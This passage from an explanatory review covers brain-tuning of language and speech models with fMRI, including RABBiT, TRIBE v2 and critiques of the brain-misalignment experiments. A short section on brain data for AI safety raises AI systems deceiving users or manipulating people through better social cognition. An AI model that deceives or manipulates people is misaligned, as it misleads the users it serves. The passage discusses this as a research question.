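| BERT, Moth | 6 of 6 | Preserving ahead, p < 0.01 | Tuned ahead, p < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | Preserving ahead, p = 0.055 | No significant difference reported |
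| GPT-2, Moth | 3 of 6 | No consistent difference | Tuned ahead, p < 0.001 |
| Llama, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | Preserving ahead, p < 0.001 | Tuned ahead, p < 0.001 |
| Llama, Moth | Given as 8, though only 6 took part | Preserving ahead, p < 0.001 | Tuned ahead, p < 0.01 |

### Is brain alignment necessary?

Averaged over all six combinations, the brain-preserving models had a significantly higher win rate. Merlin and Toneva think this suggests that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence.

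The word "necessary" overstates the result, because the misaligned models still predicted some brain activity and, by design, modelled the stories about as well as the comparison models. They lost more often on the tests, which is a difference of degree. Merlin and Toneva divided the tests into syntax, semantics, discourse, reasoning and morphology, but none of the five averaged differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the loss can't be clearly tied to any one part of language. Syntax comes closest to a consistent pattern, with a significant loss in all four combinations that used BERT or Llama.

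The GPT-2 results give the claim little support. The result on *Harry Potter* just missed significance, and the results on the Moth stories were inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistency to weaker removal of brain information, which is plausible, since alignment fell significantly in only three of six participants. Leaving out unsuccessful attempts at misalignment is reasonable, because they can't be used to measure its effects, but it limits the findings to participants for whom the method worked, who may be those with the clearest recordings.

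The check on language modelling is also fairly weak. Merlin and Toneva measured language modelling on held-out parts of the same chapter or stories, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If the misaligned models had become slightly worse at language in general, they would score lower on the benchmark for that reason alone. Testing them on a large sample of unrelated text would help settle this.

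Merlin and Toneva also trained brain-tuned versions by removing the reversal layer and rewarding higher correlations. These beat the brain-preserving models in all six combinations, but training against shuffled scans may have harmed the brain-preserving models. The original models are a stricter comparison, and the brain-tuned versions beat them significantly in four of the six combinations. However, the brain-tuned models had also received extra language training on the stories, and no version was given that training alone, so the scans may not account for all of the improvement.

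A deeper problem is that the reversal probably also removes linguistic information from the model, because brain activity in language regions depends on the words a person reads, their meanings and, to some extent, their grammar. Classifiers that detect word meanings and grammar from the model's representations should then do worse, even if brain activity matters only for the linguistic information it reflects. The shuffled control can't test this, because shuffled scans contain no linguistic information about the text.

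A better control would use the same reversal against a target that reflects language but doesn't come from a brain, such as another language model's representations. Merlin and Toneva could match the two versions on how much predictable information each had lost. If removing brain information still did more damage, the information identified by the brain recordings would be especially important for language. Without that comparison, the experiment supports only the conclusion that the information that lets these models predict brain activity overlaps with information they use for language. That is still more than a correlation between scores could establish, because they changed the models and observed the consequences.

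### Would a more brain-like model be safer?

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose using brain data to make AI systems safer. Most training data record what people do, such as the text they write or the answers they prefer. A model can imitate this behaviour through a shortcut that works in familiar situations but fails in new ones. Brain recordings also reflect how people arrive at their behaviour. Training on them would be a form of process supervision, which rewards a model for following the right steps as well as reaching the right result.

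Mineault and colleagues expect this to be most useful where people can't easily explain or label what they are doing, as in moral judgement and social intuition. It might also help where a hidden state, such as an intention to deceive, matters more than outward behaviour.

One objection is that human brains also produce cruelty and deceit. Mineault and colleagues accept this and suggest copying only selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation. But brain scans aren't labelled to show which features are desirable, and the group's brain-tuning trains a model to predict all the reliable activity in the chosen regions.

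Cost is another difficulty. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and many other kinds of behaviour at most 10. The best result in their survey for decoding text from fMRI was about 7 bits per second, and fMRI data is much more expensive to collect. They therefore think large-scale brain recording makes sense only if it reveals something that behaviour can't, or becomes cheaper per bit.

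They called the speech results of Moussa and colleagues highly promising, but noted that nobody had yet clearly shown that brain data brings a benefit directly relevant to safety. One attempt to tune language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions had found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

The experiments described here don't fill that gap, because they tested speech, grammar, word meaning and sarcasm, but not whether a model is honest or refuses to cause harm. The *Friends* study comes closest, but its results are not especially encouraging for the proposal. The improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar material, where process supervision is supposed to help. Policzer and colleagues also warn that better social cognition could make an AI system better at manipulating people. To test the proposal directly, researchers would need to make brain-tuned and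 brain-misaligned versions of a model that holds conversations and carries out tasks, then compare how often each deceives its users.

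## Can brain-tuned models predict new people's brain activity, and what does that teach neuroscience?

An encoding model fitted to one person is of little use for anyone else. Each regression predicts one voxel in that person's brain, and brains differ in size, folding and the boundaries between regions. To study a new person, researchers have to collect hours of scans and fit new regressions. The first brain-tuned speech models had the same weakness because each was tuned on a single participant.

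### Tuning one model on several people

Moussa and Toneva addressed this in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They projected everyone's recordings onto a common map of the cortical surface, so that each point lies at roughly the same anatomical place in every brain. They kept about 30,000 points in the auditory cortex and late language regions. One linear head could then predict activity at these points for all participants.

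For each stretch of a story, the researchers compared the model's prediction with one participant's recording and updated the model, then did the same with the next participant's. This worked better than averaging the recordings first, perhaps because averaging discards information in individual responses. It also worked better than giving each participant a separate head.

They tuned the speech model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-8 correction to a 768-by-768 matrix takes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Together, the corrections amounted to only 0.625% of the model's parameters. Neither higher ranks nor tuning the whole model brought further improvement.

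Moussa and Toneva tuned Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT on the three Moth participants with the most data, about 16 hours of stories each, and kept the other five for testing. Those five still needed their own encoding models, but with the tuned model's representations, about a fifth of the usual recordings was enough to match the original model's best alignment. For someone with 6.4 hours of recordings, that is roughly an hour and a quarter. Models tuned on a single participant needed about twice as much data. With all the recordings, alignment rose by up to 50% in the three training participants, and it also rose in the other five.

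The advantage of tuning on several people appeared only with more than six hours of stories. It may come as much from the amount of data as from the variety of people, because three participants supply three times as many brain images as one for the same stories. A fairer comparison would match the total number of images.

The tuned models also improved predictions for 16 people in another collection, Narratives, who had listened to a 56-minute story. Their predictions were nearly as good as those of a model tuned on those 16 people. Alignment fell slightly in the auditory cortex, perhaps because Moussa and Toneva averaged over the upper-middle and later layers, which carry less information about sound. They also suspect that the larger language regions dominated the training.

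Brain-tuning also improved phoneme identification and sentence classification, but a speech model tuned on Llama 2's representations again did just as well. Tuning on Llama 2 raised brain alignment too, but always by less than brain-tuning did.

### How RABBiT works

An hour of scanning per person is still a lot for a large study. *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, July 2026) presented a model that can predict new listeners' brain activity without any scans of them, then adapt to an individual listener with a few minutes of recordings.

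RABBiT starts with Wav2vec2.0, which turns each second of audio into 50 representations. The researchers brain-tuned Wav2vec2.0 together with the rest of the system. The next stage works out which moments of speech matter for each of 30 brain regions. Earlier brain-tuning averaged over a window of audio, so every moment counted equally for every region. RABBiT instead learns a list of numbers, called a query, for each region. The more closely a moment's representation matches the query, the more that moment contributes to *z*, the region's summary of the recent speech.

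The last stage turns *z* into a prediction for every point in the region:

*ŷ* = π(*z*) Φ + ρ(*z*) Δ

The predicted activity is a weighted sum of two sets of activity patterns across the region. Φ contains 100 patterns shared by all participants, and Δ contains 15 patterns that describe how one participant differs from the others. The weights, π(*z*) and ρ(*z*), are calculated from the speech and set how strongly each pattern appears at a given moment.

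For example, an invented region with two points might have one shared pattern, (1, 2), and one personal pattern, (1, −1). If the speech leads to weights of 0.5 for the shared pattern and 0.1 for the personal one, the prediction is (0.5, 1.0) + (0.1, −0.1), which equals (0.6, 0.9).

For a new person Δ is unknown, so Moussa and Toneva substitute the average of the training participants' personal patterns. Without this second term, the prediction loses about half its signal. The "personal" patterns evidently include much that people share, so the equation doesn't cleanly separate shared patterns from individual ones.

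The training data came from only six people, who watched *Friends* for about 39 hours each. RABBiT received just the soundtrack.

### Predicting a group

Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT on seven stories from Narratives and an English audiobook of *Le Petit Prince*, with a total of 324 listeners. Their appendix counts a participant once for each story they heard, so the number of different people may be lower.

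They call this test zero-shot because it uses no scans of the listeners. They compared RABBiT's predictions with the average recording of everyone who heard the same story. Averaging cancels much of the noise and most of what is peculiar to one person. A good score therefore means that RABBiT can predict a group's typical response to a new story, which is useful but falls far short of predicting a particular stranger's brain activity.

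This also affects the claim that RABBiT outperforms predictions based on other people's brains. In the primary auditory cortex, RABBiT's predictions correlated with the group average at about 0.55, while the average of the other listeners correlated with a left-out individual at about 0.27. But the second figure involves a single noisy recording, so it was likely to be lower anyway. According to the appendix, it is not a strict ceiling for the first.

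The comparison with Meta's TRIBE v2 is more informative, because both models predicted the same averages. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained TRIBE v2 on about 452 hours of recordings from 25 people, as described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. It combines large pretrained models of video, sound and text, and is about 80 times the size of RABBiT. RABBiT was more accurate in the auditory cortex and the language regions of the temporal lobe, and about equal in the frontal language regions. TRIBE v2 was better in the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. For one Narratives story, RABBiT's average correlation across language regions was 0.10 higher than TRIBE v2's.

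The test favoured RABBiT, which specialises in speech. TRIBE v2 also predicts responses to films and pictures, and its video input was blank for these stories. d'Ascoli and colleagues had trained it to cope with missing inputs, so the comparison is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about which model is better overall. It does show that a small model can beat a much larger one at predicting responses to speech.

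Brain-tuning seems to be the main reason the model predicts new people's brain activity well. When Moussa and Toneva used the speech model without brain-tuning, zero-shot accuracy fell to about 60% of the brain-tuned model's. Removing the region queries also reduced accuracy significantly. Replacing the shared and personal patterns with a full set of weights for each participant made no significant difference, although it required about five times as many parameters. A larger speech model didn't help much either.

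### Adapting to one person

They tested adaptation on 19 people who had heard a 56-minute Narratives story. They adapted RABBiT to each person using 5 to 40 minutes of data from the start of the story, then predicted that person's activity in the last ten minutes. Adaptation changes only the function ρ, which means adjusting about 115,000 parameters, compared with some 222 million in an ordinary encoding model. The patterns in Δ stay at their average, so RABBiT can learn when a new person's brain expresses these patterns but can't learn new ones.

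The table shows the average change in correlation across auditory and language regions, relative to prediction without any scans of the person.

| Method | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABBiT, adapted | +21% | +31% | +48% | +52% | +56% |
| Ordinary regression, brain-tuned speech model | −17% | +2% | +28% | +37% | +49% |
| Ordinary regression, original speech model, layer 8 | −9% | +4% | +30% | +43% | +47% |

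RABBiT's lead is large with five minutes of scans and modest with forty. The percentages also exaggerate the gains because the starting values are low. Across the language regions combined, five minutes of scans raised the correlation from about 0.14 to about 0.15. The gains were largest in the higher language regions, where people differ most, as expected from a method for capturing individual differences.

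The two lower rows show that, with a well-chosen layer, the original speech model did about as well as the brain-tuned one, which weakens the case for brain-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that brain-tuned models need only a fifth as much data, although the two studies used different stories and amounts of data.

Spatial autocorrelation could also inflate the scores, because neighbouring points in the brain have similar fMRI signals. A model could score well at thousands of points by predicting only one smooth rise and fall for the whole region. Moussa and Toneva checked this by subtracting each region's average from both the recordings and the predictions. After ten minutes of adaptation, RABBiT's correlation with what remained was 0.073, against 0.033 for a regression on the original model's last layer, the weaker of the two layers they tried. So RABBiT predicts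 some finer detail, but its correlation with the regional averages was higher, at 0.179. Moussa and Toneva accept that the control doesn't remove the problem entirely.

### AI models as model organisms

Predicting brain activity better does not yet explain it. With a conventional computational model, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the brain works, then build the mechanism it proposes and test it. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a pretrained language model this way. In the June 2026 essay, Toneva argues that such a model is more like a fruit fly, a complex system that researchers must investigate before they can learn anything from it about people.

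On this view, a single "brain score" is a poor guide because a model can score high without sharing a mechanism with the brain, as the word-length case showed. Toneva wants researchers to find the mechanisms inside a model, disrupt them, and see which ones affect its resemblance to the brain. If the resemblance is too weak, brain-tuning can strengthen it.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, gives a stronger version of the same warning about scores. Jia put language models through a series of checks using electrode and MEG data, and none of the 146 combined results passed. Controls such as random features, or the model's own features shifted in time, could explain the apparent matches. The analysis did not include brain-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning fixes the problem.

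The comparison with fruit flies has a weak point. Flies and people share ancestry, which gives biologists some reason to expect shared mechanisms. Researchers have no such reason with language models, as Toneva recognises, so they have to establish each similarity separately.

#### Order of processing

Brain-tuned models may help neuroscientists study the order of speech processing, which in the brain runs from the auditory cortex to the late language regions. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, compared this order with the order of layers in Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. In the original models, the upper-middle layers predicted the late language regions best, and the last layers predicted them no better than the first. After brain-tuning, the last layers predicted these regions best. The last layers also became worse at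 predicting the primary auditory cortex, while the early layers still predicted it well.

The training setup partly explains this, because the prediction head is attached to the model's output and so training pushes the last layers to match the brain recordings. But the training voxels also included the auditory cortex, and the last layers did not get better at predicting activity there, so the training setup alone does not explain the division of labour.

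Tests of what each layer contains match the brain's order less closely. Sound frequencies were easiest to read from the early and middle layers, as expected. Phonemes, although they are units of sound, were easiest to read from the last layers of the tuned models. The layers that best identified whole words hardly changed. Moussa and Toneva suggest that recognising a word may help to identify its phonemes, or that the word test was too easy. Either way, the results show a progression from simple to more complex features of speech, but only weak evidence of a progression from sound to meaning.

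#### Simulated experiments

A model organism should also respond sensibly to experiments. To locate a person's language network, neuroscientists can play clear speech and a version too distorted to understand, then compare the brain's responses. Moussa and Toneva ran this experiment on RABBiT with 32 pairs of recordings. Although RABBiT had never been trained on distorted speech, it predicted stronger responses to clear speech in several known language areas, including the left anterior temporal cortex and angular gyrus, mostly on the left side of the brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues similarly used TRIBE v2 to recover the areas that respond to faces, places and written characters.

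RABBiT's queries also roughly reflect how the language system is organised. Moussa and Toneva started at the primary auditory cortex and moved each time to the region with the most similar query. The resulting order closely matched the accepted one, which runs from hearing to the frontal language regions. Only 0.11% of all possible ways to reassign the left-hemisphere queries matched it as closely. However, neighbouring regions have similar signals, and that alone might produce much of this order.

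These results reproduce what neuroscientists already knew. That is a sensible first test, and a model that passes it could help researchers try out an experiment before paying for scanner time. To teach them something new, a model would have to make a surprising prediction that later scans confirmed. Toneva writes that brain-tuned models are beginning to process features of speech that nobody has identified. If so, identifying them would be the best demonstration of the approach.

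#### From slow scans to fast electrodes

Brain-tuned models might also have learned quirks of fMRI, such as the behaviour of blood vessels, instead of anything about neurons. In another group, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) found evidence against this, reported in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*. They tuned the speech model WavLM on fMRI from three people, then used it to predict recordings from 1,268 electrodes on the brains of nine patients who listened to a podcast. These electrodes record electrical activity directly, but such data are scarce because doctors implant the electrodes only for medical reasons.

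The tuned models predicted the electrode signals better than the original did, especially in the auditory cortex. With one image every two seconds, fMRI can't capture changes faster than 0.25 cycles per second, but predictions improved above that limit too. The power of the prediction error fell only slightly, by 1.16% below the limit and 0.6% above it. Predictions still improved when Vaidya and colleagues halved the rate of the fMRI data used for tuning, since the fastest part of the signal is mostly noise.

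This is some of the strongest evidence that brain-tuning captures something about neural activity itself, because the people, the story and the kind of recording were all different. It doesn't show that brain data were essential, because the study didn't include a version tuned on a text model or on phonemes, and Vaidya and colleagues note that such tuning can also make speech models more brain-like.

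### Will more data help?

In the electrode study, predictions improved steadily with more fMRI data. d'Ascoli and colleagues likewise found no plateau for TRIBE v2 as they increased the hours of recording per person. But both trends come from adding more of the same kind of data.

Mixing collections was less successful. When Moussa and Toneva added about 63 hours of Moth recordings to RABBiT's *Friends* data, the number of training participants doubled to 12, but the average correlation on four Narratives stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. The combined model did as well as before on *Friends* itself, so the drop was not due to too little training. Differences between the collections, such as their scanners, timing and material, may have outweighed the benefit of the added data. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on four collections together, so mixing is possible, but their scaling test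 varied the amount of data within only one of them.

The evidence so far is narrow. RABBiT and the other brain-tuned speech models learned from English speech and were tested mostly on people lying still and listening to it. Studying reading, conversation and other languages will require new kinds of recordings, and the Moth result suggests that adding these to the existing ones may not be enough without a better way to handle the differences between them.
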